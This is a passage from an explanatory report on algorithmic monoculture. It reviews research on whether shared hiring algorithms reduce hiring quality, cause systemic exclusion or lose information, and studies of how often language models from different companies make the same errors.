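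The guarantee requires that every ranking be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A program that marks down career gaps regardless of ability breaks this condition. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the wrong order is at most twice as likely as the right one, the firms still get at least a fifth of the best possible total value, instead of at least half. Without any limit on the bias, the best total can exceed the actual one by a factor that grows with the number of firms. They prove this with an example they call unrealistic, in which the shared ranking always puts one good candidate first and the worthless ones next, ahead of the most valuable candidate.

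A guarantee of half is not very reassuring, because it allows a loss many times larger than those in the calculated examples. But the examples suggest that employers lose little when a shared ranking is unbiased and actually more accurate.

### Markets with many employers

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) goes beyond two firms with one vacancy each and models a large market in which applicants also have preferences among employers. Every applicant has a true value, and every employer sees an estimate of it that contains some error. Under monoculture all employers see the same estimate, while under polyculture each makes its own independent error. Employers make offers to everyone whose estimate clears a cutoff, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills the posts.

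Under monoculture, an applicant has one shared estimate that must clear the cutoff, whereas under polyculture she gets a job if the highest of her separate estimates clears it. Peng and Garg prove that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning roughly that large errors become rare faster than on an exponential curve, employers under polyculture hire only the best applicants when the number of employers is large enough. If there are posts for half the applicants, the better half get them. Adding employers doesn't correct the mistakes made under monoculture. In a large enough market, employers therefore hire better applicants under polyculture, even if each separate assessment is much less accurate than the shared one.

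The reason is that the highest of many estimates can be very informative. Suppose errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and two applicants have true values of 0.7 and 0.5. If each applicant is estimated once, the weaker one comes out ahead 32% of the time. If 25 employers each make their own estimates and we compare each applicant's highest estimate, the weaker one comes out ahead less than 0.4% of the time. Both applicants almost certainly meet some employer whose error is close to 0.5, so the two errors nearly cancel and the ranking reflects the applicants' true values.

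The result reverses if very large errors are common enough. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, consider long-tailed errors, for which an error that exceeds some very high level will almost certainly exceed a slightly higher one too. When many independent employers make such errors, every applicant has the same chance of a job, whatever their true value.

For example, suppose the chance of an overestimate larger than x is 1/x. If one applicant needs an overestimate of 2 to clear an employer's cutoff and a weaker one needs 3, their chances are 50% and 33%. But when many employers each make their own errors of this kind, cutoffs have to rise to keep too many applicants from clearing at least one. If the same two applicants then need overestimates of 100 and 101, their chances are 1% and 0.99%, and merit hardly matters. A single shared estimate would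 at least preserve whatever information it contained.

Exponential errors lie between the two cases. In Peng and Garg's simulation with 2,000 students and 1,000 college places, adding more colleges made little difference to who got in.

These theorems assume particular kinds of error, and which kind real recruiters make is an empirical question. A recruiter who occasionally rates a very weak candidate highly is closer to the long-tailed case than one whose ratings are always slightly off. Both papers also define polyculture as fully independent judgment, but separate systems built from common parts may not be fully independent.

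### What applicants gain and lose

Monoculture has a benefit for applicants in this market. An applicant whose shared estimate clears the cutoff gets an offer from every employer she applied to and can choose her favourite. With separate estimates, she may get only one or two offers, probably not from the employer she likes best. Peng and Garg prove that under monoculture everyone who gets a job gets it at their first choice. The theorem assumes that applicants' preferences are random and so spread evenly over employers. It could not hold if everyone wanted to work at the same firm, but in simulations with more similar preferences, monoculture still gave applicants better matches on average.

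A strong applicant is almost certain to find some job under polyculture, while under monoculture one bad estimate can leave her with none. Monoculture may improve her chance of getting her first choice but reduce her chance of getting any job, so which system she prefers depends on how much risk she can bear. The same number of people are employed either way, because the number of jobs in the model is fixed.

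Monoculture also removes the advantage of sending many applications. If every employer sees the same estimate, an applicant only needs to apply to her favourite. Under polyculture, each application is another chance to be overestimated, which favours people with the time and money to apply widely. Peng and Garg cite American college admissions, where some application fees reach $100 and students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

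### Arbitrary rules at scale

An average over the whole market can hide what happens to one person. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask when a bad selection rule wrongs the person it rejects. Suppose one employer interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. Rejected applicants might call the rule arbitrary, and Creel and Hellman think they would mean that it serves the employer's aims badly. But an employer doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently, so the rule may be foolish without wronging anyone. An employer does wrong applicants if it ignores its advertised criteria or discriminates by race, but that is because it breaks a commitment or discriminates. Racial discrimination would be wrong even if it served the employer's aims.

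Machine-learning systems can pick up arbitrary rules from accidents in their training data. If the few Williams College graduates in the data happened to be poor employees, a system might learn to reject every Williams graduate. This would be an inconvenience to those graduates if one firm used the system, but if a whole industry used it, they would be denied a large share of the jobs open to them. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale requires a justification, whatever rule produces it. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and although an accurate rule helps employers, that may not be enough to justify severe harm to the person excluded.

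Buying from different vendors may not prevent the exclusion, because different algorithms can learn the same accidental patterns from the same data. Creel and Hellman point to medical AI, where the American patient data used in deep learning came disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York.

Their preferred remedy is to introduce some randomness. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and ten are qualified. One program accepts all ten except Juan, and another accepts all ten except Alice. Each makes one mistake, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If ten employers all use the program that rejects Juan, he gets no interview anywhere. If each employer picks one of the two programs at random, he has about a one in 1,000 chance of rejection by all ten, and so does Alice. The employers still make ten mistakes in all, but the mistakes are almost always split between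 Juan and Alice.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that when the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm changes who goes without work but not how many do. They also describe a later version of the argument, by Creel, which appeals to what people could reasonably accept. It holds that excluded people can reasonably reject a shared system if an alternative that imposes little burden would reduce systemic exclusion and not merely shift it to others.

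*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of repeated rejection in about 4 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In simulations of wider job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Some of these applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so the repeated rejections were not necessarily errors.

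### Bottlenecks to opportunity

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar et al., 2023) applies a theory by the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin to algorithms. Fishkin uses the term "bottleneck" for a decision point that controls access to later opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, or if failing it bars people outright instead of only putting them at a disadvantage. Its legitimacy depends separately on how well its use can be justified.

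Fishkin develops a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society that gives all its wealth and esteem to warriors and chooses them by a contest at age sixteen. Warriors' children eat better and train more, so even an accurate contest favours them. Even if every child attended the same military academy from birth and had an equal chance in the contest, a child with a gift for scholarship or craftwork would still have a complaint, because fighting would be the only route to a good life. A gifted fighter might also have one if the contest overlooked her particular strengths.

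A shared hiring algorithm can make a bottleneck more severe because it covers more jobs and leaves rejected applicants fewer alternatives. Jain and colleagues argue that a severe enough bottleneck should be eased even if it is legitimate. Creel and Hellman similarly hold that accuracy may not justify systemic exclusion.

However, Jain and colleagues think the only essential variety is in the people who actually get opportunities, not in a system's components, criteria, decision processes or decision-makers. They imagine a rich society in which a single algorithm allocates everything, but 99% of people do well each year and the excluded 1% changes every time, so nobody is permanently shut out. A society with many different algorithms that all favoured the same small group would be worse.

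On this account, lasting exclusion is the problem, and sharing an algorithm is objectionable only when it causes such exclusion. How far the objection applies to hiring software depends on what other routes into work exist. A program that screens graduates for one industry is a much milder bottleneck than the warrior contest.

### Which harms need an unrewarded attribute

Hiring quality can fall without any attribute going unrewarded. Both firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model want good staff and choose the ranking that gets them better staff. But no one rewards either firm for the benefit its independent judgment brings to the other. This benefit could be counted as an unrewarded attribute called variety, but it would be an unusual one, because it depends on how two rankings relate and can't be found by inspecting either ranking alone. The same is true of the loss in Peng and Garg's larger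 market.

Sharing an algorithm can improve an unrewarded attribute. In Peng and Garg's model, more applicants end up at the workplace they like best when employers share an algorithm, even though employers gain nothing from this.

Systemic exclusion can also begin without the neglect of any quality. Employers reward accuracy, but even an accurate program makes some mistakes, and employers who share the program repeat them. The exclusion persists partly because employers don't reward vendors for preventing it. Their performance measures do not normally count whether the people they reject find work elsewhere, and they would rarely know. Vendors therefore have little commercial reason to add randomness that would spread the mistakes among more applicants, even when doing so would have almost no drawback.

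The bottleneck argument applies even when a strict, accurate contest shuts people out while measuring everything the selectors want. It also applies when a shared test omits a talent, such as calming an angry customer, that some employers would have looked for if they had designed their own tests. People with that talent then lose their advantage everywhere at once. Of these critics' arguments, this is the closest to the claim that sharing spreads neglect, but as with the rejection letters, it depends on some employers rewarding the talent.

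## The case that shared algorithms are less harmful than feared

The fullest defence of shared algorithms comes from Hedden and Manish Raghavan, writing in 2026. Raghavan had also co-written the 2021 paper that began the debate, in which two firms lose by sharing a better ranking. Hedden and Raghavan reviewed the objections made since then and concluded that the best-known one, systemic exclusion, fails. They think concerns about applicants' efforts count both for and against shared algorithms. They take the loss of information more seriously, but argue that a well-designed shared algorithm could avoid most of it.

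They mostly discuss an extreme case in which algorithms rank all the candidates and make every hiring decision without human help. They reason that if complete uniformity does little harm there, partial uniformity probably does little harm either.

### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan point out that when firms compete for the same people, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm. If the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, whom the first firm turned down. As long as the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

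Their example has three candidates, here called Ann, Ben and Cal, and two firms with one post each. If every ranking is equally likely, Cal's risk of being jobless is one in three whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm can rank the three in six ways, and Cal is jobless in the two that put him last. Separate algorithms give 36 pairs of rankings. The first firm hires Ann in two of its six rankings, and the second firm then prefers Ben to Cal in three of its six, so six pairs leave Cal out. Another six pairs do so when the first firm hires Ben, which makes 12 out of 36.

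Hedden and Raghavan also explain why people expect a different answer. Suppose three firms each hire everyone who scores above a fixed mark, and half of all applicants pass any given test. Of 100 applicants, 50 get jobs if the firms share a test, and about 88 do if the firms use three independent tests. But this comparison assumes that the firms have 38 more jobs to offer when they use different tests, and nobody has shown that using different tests creates jobs.

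Peng and Garg first made this point, but more cautiously. They note that the quality of matches might affect how many jobs firms offer later, and that their results don't address biases that a shared algorithm could spread. The argument also doesn't establish who goes without work. In their large-market model, separate algorithms could do better at leaving out the weakest candidates.

### Screening and unfilled posts

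Many hiring algorithms only decide whose application a recruiter reads, and the number of applicants who pass this screening isn't fixed. The vendor pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues studied, recommended every applicant who scored above 0.5, or 58% of applicants for the average position. The number of people no employer considers can therefore rise or fall depending on how similar the models are, even if the number of jobs stays the same.

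Hedden and Raghavan reply that a recruiter's attention is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They compare screening to a sports league, in which a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They accept that an applicant who gets past the screen may gain confidence or interview practice. Their reply is fair for an applicant who never learns that she passed, but less convincing for one whose strengths only show in conversation, because a system that lets more people through also gives recruiters more chances to correct its mistakes.

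The pymetrics records are somewhat reassuring about how widely the same applicant is rejected. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and people tend to look for similar ones.

Sharing an algorithm can also leave jobs unfilled. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied firms that see the same scores and can interview only a limited number of applicants. Suppose 1,000 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each score is the applicant's chance of passing an interview. Two firms can each interview 200 people, and anyone who would pass at one firm would pass at the other. If both interview the top 200, they make about 180 hires in total. If they divide the top 400 between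 them, they make about 320.

Firms that anticipate each other's choices would spread out across applicants on their own, and in numerical tests the best centrally planned outcome was never more than 15% better than the one these firms reached. But they need to know how many rivals are interviewing each applicant. Baek and colleagues show that a firm might need hundreds of observations to infer even a simple version of this information from its own records, so the platform would have to disclose it.

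Hedden and Raghavan mention such congestion as a small caveat. It may matter more where interviews are scarce, but firms can readvertise unfilled posts, and Baek and colleagues did not compare shared scores with separate ones.

### Groups, chances and repeated exclusion

Even if the total number of jobless candidates is fixed, sharing an algorithm could do harm by concentrating joblessness in one social group. Suppose 100 candidates apply to 90 firms with one post each. A shared algorithm shuts out a group of ten completely only if it ranks all ten at the bottom. Ninety separate algorithms are unlikely to share the same prejudice, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that they could shut out the group without sharing it. A candidate can come second on every firm's list and still be jobless if each firm has a different favourite.

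Whether a shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture to exclude a whole group depends on what we know about the available algorithms. If we know nothing and treat their rankings as random, the risks are equal. If every algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a whole group, while a mixture might not. If none does, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by accident.

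The last assumption isn't much help in practice. If rankings are random, the chance that a particular group of ten applicants will be the ten left without jobs is about one in 17 trillion, so any realistic danger has to come from bias. The pymetrics data suggest some bias, which varies across positions. Bommasani and colleagues found that for 10.6% of positions, the models recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful racial group, by a statistically significant margin. In such a market, the harm depends on whether the same applicants keep encountering the biased models, which can't be determined by counting jobs.

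Another version of the exclusion objection is that a fixed shared algorithm either guarantees a candidate a job or gives them no chance of one, whereas a mixture of algorithms gives most people some chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires giving everyone a chance when some candidates are better qualified. Even if it does, a system that gives everyone a chance may be further from the fair chances than one that doesn't. If two people's claims justified chances of 90% and 10%, guaranteeing the first person the job would be closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

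The remaining version of the concern is that a shared algorithm may reject the same people every year. Jain and colleagues thought this lasting exclusion was the real harm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can be surprisingly unresponsive. Suppose two firms each hire one person. One prefers Ann, then Ben, then Cal, and the other prefers Cal, then Ben, then Ann, so they hire Ann and Cal. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire Cal and Ann, and Ben is still jobless. If the firms had shared a ranking, reversing it would have changed who was left out.

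They add that if separate algorithms are collectively more accurate, they may also be more consistent, so the same weak candidates would fail year after year. This is a good answer to the claim that variety always spreads opportunity, but it does not show how long real rejections last. That would require records that follow the same applicants for years.

### Effort and gaming

Critics might also object that a shared algorithm gives applicants too little control over their prospects, since they can't raise their score between applications if every firm uses the same stored one. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sensible algorithm would take new evidence into account. The opposite worry is that applicants have too much control, because a single test rewards them for learning its tricks. But an applicant who faces many tests might also learn the tricks of one firm's test, because that could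 raise her chances there by more than real improvement would raise them at any firm.

Their illustration comes from American college admissions, which uses two entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT. If half of colleges accept only one exam and half only the other, a student with enough time can prepare for both and compete in two separate pools. If every college accepts either exam, each student takes the one that suits her and competes with everybody. The change gives more choice to students who could prepare for only one exam and removes an advantage from those who could prepare for both. Whether that is an improvement depends little on the sharing itself.

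### One algorithm made from many

Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate judgments can bring more information to a market than a single judgment of the same quality. They doubt that the advantage is as large as it is in the models, because errors are less independent in practice. Human recruiters share prejudices, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with foreign accents, much as algorithms share training data.

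Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every company was about as common as it would have been if the companies had decided independently. But the researchers had made the CVs equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about, so the result is weaker evidence about applicants who differ in ability.

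The more important reply is that a shared algorithm can combine many judgments. For example, an ensemble might average ten firms' scores for each candidate and give every firm the result. In the large-market model, firms sharing an ensemble that used each candidate's highest score would hire only the best candidates once it contained enough algorithms, just as firms with separate algorithms would. A suitable average can do better because it uses all the scores, whereas the market responds mostly to the highest.

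Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate contained random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, firms hired one person each in a random order. In the other, each firm had ten jobs and candidates had their own preferences among firms. They ran each simulation 1,000 times and scored each system from 0 (the worst possible hires) to 1 (the best).

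The ensemble did best in every case, with separate algorithms close behind and an ordinary shared algorithm further behind. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces the noise from 0.5 to about 0.16, so every firm using the ensemble chooses with much better information than it would have alone. The ranking is therefore unsurprising, and it depends on the ordinary shared algorithm having a single noisy estimate while the other two systems draw on many.

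Building the ensemble may be impractical. One employer's algorithm might use a personality test while another's searches social media, and collecting both kinds of data for every applicant could cost more than the extra accuracy is worth. To reproduce the variety of human recruiters, a vendor would have to ask each of them about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automation. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge both problems. They show that uniform decisions can be well informed, but they give no reason to expect vendors to build good ensembles.

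### What competition can correct

Even without a good ensemble, market competition can limit the harm. If all of a firm's rivals use one algorithm that overlooks good people, the firm can gain by finding those people another way. A shared algorithm can then stay in use only if it is accurate enough to overlook few of them.

The main support for the view that shared algorithms are less harmful than feared is a bound that Kleinberg and colleagues first presented in 2025. It limits the loss from self-interested choices of ranking to a factor of two. Hedden and Raghavan infer that the option to share an algorithm can do only modest damage to welfare.

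A small version of the proof's worst case shows how nearly half the value can be lost. Ten firms choose among 1,024 candidates, of whom one is worth 1, another is worth 0.8 and the rest are worth nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and orders the rest at random. Another puts the two valuable candidates somewhere in the top ten, in random order. If all ten firms use the second ranking, they hire both valuable candidates, for a total of 1.8. If all use the first, they hire the best candidate and almost certainly miss the other, for a total of about 1.01. Yet when all use the first ranking, each firm can expect about 0.101, and a firm that switched to the second on its own could expect only about 0.098.

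The firms share a single ranking in both the good outcome and the bad one, and the loss comes from each firm's wish for a chance at the best candidate. The factor-of-two bound covers every bad choice of ranking that competition can sustain, and sharing accounts for only some of those choices, so the bound does not measure the harm from sharing.

Competition can also produce variety directly when copies are worth less than originals. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of drug companies that all use the same algorithm to find promising compounds. Only one company can patent a given compound, so the others have good reason to look further down the algorithm's list. The incentive is weaker for film awards. Every jury could honour the same actor, but audiences would then lose interest in the later ceremonies.

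### Lost exploration

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to shared algorithms, which critics had barely developed, is that a system that always recommends what currently looks best may never reveal that something else is better. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate's profile, a platform may stop showing it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

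They study this with a bandit problem, a standard model of choice between options of unknown quality. Each of two options succeeds with its own fixed but unknown probability, and everyone starts with the same small sample of results from both. People then choose one at a time, each picking the option with the higher success rate so far, without trying to gather information for others.

Suppose one restaurant pleases 70% of diners and another pleases 60%, and each starts with a single review. There is an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that the better restaurant's first review is bad and the other's is good. The better restaurant's average is then zero. The other's can fall but will never reach zero, so nobody goes to the better restaurant again.

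Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that such failures can occur under a wide range of short-sighted behaviour. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports that the probability of failure can be substantial even when people start with many samples, and that some chance of failure is typical.

Hedden and Raghavan model monoculture as a single restaurant review app on which every diner sees all earlier reviews, and polyculture as several apps, each showing only the starting reviews and those of its own users. Society fails if even someone who read every review on every app would not identify the better restaurant. They prove that once enough people have chosen, this failure is more likely with one app than with several.

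The proof relies on each app eventually settling on one restaurant for good. Let p be the chance, given the starting reviews, that an app settles on the worse one. The chance of failure in the long run is p with one app and at most p^k with k apps, because all of them have to settle on the worse restaurant. If the apps split between the two, both restaurants accumulate reviews without limit, and the averages show which is better. If p is 30%, three apps reduce the risk to 2.7% or less.

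Separate apps don't help if the shared starting reviews are misleading enough. In the 18% case, every app begins with the same bad review and the same good one, so p is 1 and adding apps changes nothing. Whatever the value of p, adding apps doesn't change the expected share of diners who end up at the worse restaurant, because each app has the same chance p of settling on it. Variety helps in this model by producing information, and diners gain from that information only if somebody combines the reviews.

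Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons why the danger may be smaller in practice. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already experiment by sometimes showing results they don't expect to be the best. Users who have unusual tastes or ignore recommendations can also generate information. A few users who like taking risks can explore enough for everyone.

Hiring adds another reason, because firms cannot all employ the same person, so most have to try somebody lower on the list. To see whether this forces enough exploration, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one in the value of the people hired and in how well the accumulated evidence identified the best candidates. An ensemble did much better than either on the value of hires and about as well as separate algorithms on the evidence.

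In the simulation, each separate employer started with its own five past results for every candidate, while employers sharing an algorithm all had the same five. Ten separate employers would therefore start with fifty results per candidate between them. Some of their advantage must come from this extra information, and the simulation doesn't show how much comes from exploration.

### The replies applied to unrewarded attributes

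Hedden and Raghavan consider who gets hired and how good the hires are, but not qualities that no employer pays for, such as a useful rejection letter. The test below applies each of their replies to such a quality and is original to this report.

The fixed-jobs reply works because a job that goes to Ann cannot go to Ben. A clear explanation in a rejection letter can go to both. The number of applicants who get one can be anything from none to all, so one group's loss need not be another's gain. Hedden and Raghavan limit the reply to settings like hiring, lending and college admissions, and concede that if juries can keep choosing the same winners, sharing a ranking would exclude more actors. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

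Without a quota, sharing can make the total worse, but it doesn't have to. Fertilizer advice is a useful case because one farmer's good advice takes nothing from another. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, modelled farms that each follow the doses recommended by one algorithm. Part of an algorithm's error is common to all the farms that use it, and the rest varies from farm to farm. Each farm bears the cost of its own errors. Society bears a further cost that grows with the square of the average error across all farms, and no single farm has a reason to count it. If the algorithms are equally accurate and their common errors are independent,

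total loss = (r/2)·[1 + λ(ρ·H + (1−ρ)/n)].

Here r is the average squared error, λ is the weight of the social cost, ρ is the common part's share of the squared error, and n is the number of farms. H is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the algorithms' shares, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 1 if all farms use the same algorithm and 1/3 if three algorithms each have a third of the farms. With Belgaid's illustrative values (λ = 20, ρ = 0.25 and n = 10,000), moving from one algorithm to three with equal shares reduces the bracket from about 6.0 to 2.7.

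Variety helps less when the alternative algorithms are less accurate. Belgaid calculated from published accuracy scores for five Moroccan cereal systems that variety would reduce the total loss by 11% to 42% if the average squared error were allowed to rise by at most 10%. The reduction would be 1% to 16% if the algorithms' common errors had a correlation of 0.5, and almost zero at 0.95. These figures are only illustrative, because the accuracy data do not measure the social cost or the correlations.

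Variety helps in this model because the errors average out to zero, so one algorithm's excess can offset another's shortfall, but it doesn't reduce a steady neglect that all the algorithms share. Suppose an algorithm recommends 10 kg too much or too little per hectare, with equal probability. If every farm uses it, the square of the average error across farms is 100. If two such algorithms with independent errors each serve half the farms, their errors cancel half the time, and the expected square falls to 50. Now suppose both also recommend an extra 20 kg because no customer pays for cleaner rivers. The expected square is then 500 with one algorithm and 450 with two. Using two algorithms still removes 50, but the 400 caused by the neglect remains.

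An ensemble has the same limitation. Averaging ten estimates of a candidate's ability removes errors that point in different directions, but combining ten programs that all write useless letters produces another useless letter. Even if one of the ten writes good letters, the ensemble may lose what makes them good. A majority vote on what to include would discard the explanation, and a system that picks the best output would keep it only if its scoring counted explanations. An ensemble can improve whatever its designer has chosen to measure, so someone would first have to measure the missing attribute.

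The market reply works only if someone profits by supplying what the shared system lacks. A firm that finds an overlooked candidate gets a good employee, but a firm that writes better letters to the people it rejects gets very little unless they apply again or tell others about it. The bound by Kleinberg and colleagues does not cover the quality of these letters, because the total it bounds is the value of the hires to the firms. The firms could achieve the best possible total even if every rejected applicant got a useless letter. Similarly, drug patents encourage companies to search for different compounds but give them no reason to develop one that nobody can patent.

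None of this proves that sharing an algorithm causes the neglect, since separate vendors may neglect the letters too. The replies don't establish that sharing is harmless for such attributes, but variety might not be any better.

The exploration objection holds up best under the test, and most of what weakens it in hiring does not apply to letters. Nothing forces employers to try different letters the way competition forces them to try different candidates. Platforms do run experiments, but they judge them by results they already track, such as clicks or completed hires. An experiment that produced clearer explanations would look like a failure if it also took slightly more of recruiters' time.

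Differences among users may still help, since a few employers might ask for explanations out of curiosity or conscience. But the theorem assumes that people record the result of every choice. If nobody asks rejected applicants whether their letters were useful, one vendor in ten could be writing excellent letters without any employer finding out.

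## Whether models from different companies fail together

An employer worried about blind spots might buy screening software from two companies. The second model protects applicants only if it makes different mistakes from the first, even if the employer combines the two in an ensemble. Researchers usually test for this by giving many models the same exam and comparing which questions they get wrong.

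### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would choose the same one a third of the time. The researchers took the models' answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

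| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random picks would.

Changing supplier removed only a small part of the excess. On the Hugging Face data, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more if they came from the same company and about 8 points more if they had the same base architecture. But the regression predicts roughly 40% agreement for two models of average accuracy that share neither. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. Buyers also can't always tell which models are alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues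 knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Random picks are a weak baseline, though, because people can make the same mistake independently. For example, those who get the capital of Australia wrong tend to say Sydney and hardly ever Hobart. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that their measure doesn't account for this.

Models sometimes appear to fail together because the test is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions, and also found that every pair shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such questions are too rare to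 explain the general pattern, but a faulty key is most likely when all the models give the same answer and are marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to hiring. Twenty models rated 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairings by hand. They then subtracted the human ratings from each model's ratings and compared the differences across models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. The shared human rating inflates this figure, because any oddity in it appears in both models' differences. If the two models and the human all rated at random with the same spread, the correlation would still be 0.5.

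Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which refines an older one called error consistency. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. The refined measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This suggests that instruction training adds to the similarity, but the analysis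 of causes was preliminary.

### How difficulty can look like dependence

Suppose half the questions in an exam are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 5% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors are independent within each half. Each model then gets 30% of all questions wrong, so a null model based only on their accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 9% of questions. But both are wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and 30.25% of the hard ones, or about 15% overall. The correlation between their errors is 0.3, and it arises only because both models took the same exam.

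Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty to the null model and reanalysed both leaderboards, with 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. (Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.) They borrowed a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(a·θ + d).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. After estimating these numbers from the data, they subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result (1 if correct, 0 if not) and checked whether these differences were correlated between two models. They treated every answer option as a separate item to keep track of which wrong answer a model chose.

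When every question had the same d, the models looked strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. When d could vary between questions, most of the correlations disappeared and some became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method judges a question's difficulty only by whether the models got it wrong. If every developer trained on the same web pages and every model learned the same falsehood from them, the formula would classify a question about that falsehood as hard.

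In their other experiment, Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, which presumably have much in common, and found almost no correlation among them. Adding other companies' models revealed correlation among OpenAI's, because some questions that had looked hard in general turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 57 simple programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and they looked unrelated when analysed alone. Their similarity emerged after the researchers added other kinds of programs, and finally 25 artificial ones that succeeded purely by chance. A group of near-copies can therefore look diverse, because the data don't show what a different system would have done.

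Their Theorem 1 shows that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however similar the models, some null model explains all the agreement without any dependence. The questions can be sorted into piles by which models got them right. Two models give four piles: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. Within a pile, each model's result is certain, so we learn nothing more about one result from the other, and the two are technically independent. With m models there are at most 2^m piles. Someone who treats the piles as kinds of question can therefore always attribute the models' agreement to differences between the questions.

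A claim that models agree too much is incomplete without a baseline for how much agreement to expect. Jo and colleagues advise choosing null models on theoretical grounds, trying several, and looking for an explanation when the results differ. They followed this advice by trying a null model in which each AI model has two abilities instead of one. On the Hugging Face data, the AI models fell into two clusters that matched who had made them, rather than a division between skills such as mathematics and reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that this leaderboard shows some real monoculture. On HELM, the two abilities reduced to one, and they say they cannot settle the question with these data.

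Goel and colleagues reported that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explained why similarity rises with accuracy. But this finding does not show how much of the total similarity comes from difficulty.

A better test measures the difficulty of each item without using the models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people for whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The study rated items as harder when people disagreed more. Nine models from seven families then judged the same items. A simulation of nine independent judges, each with the error pattern of one of the models at each level of difficulty, predicted that a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. The models' actual majority vote was right 72% of the time.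 Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely, into ten levels of difficulty.

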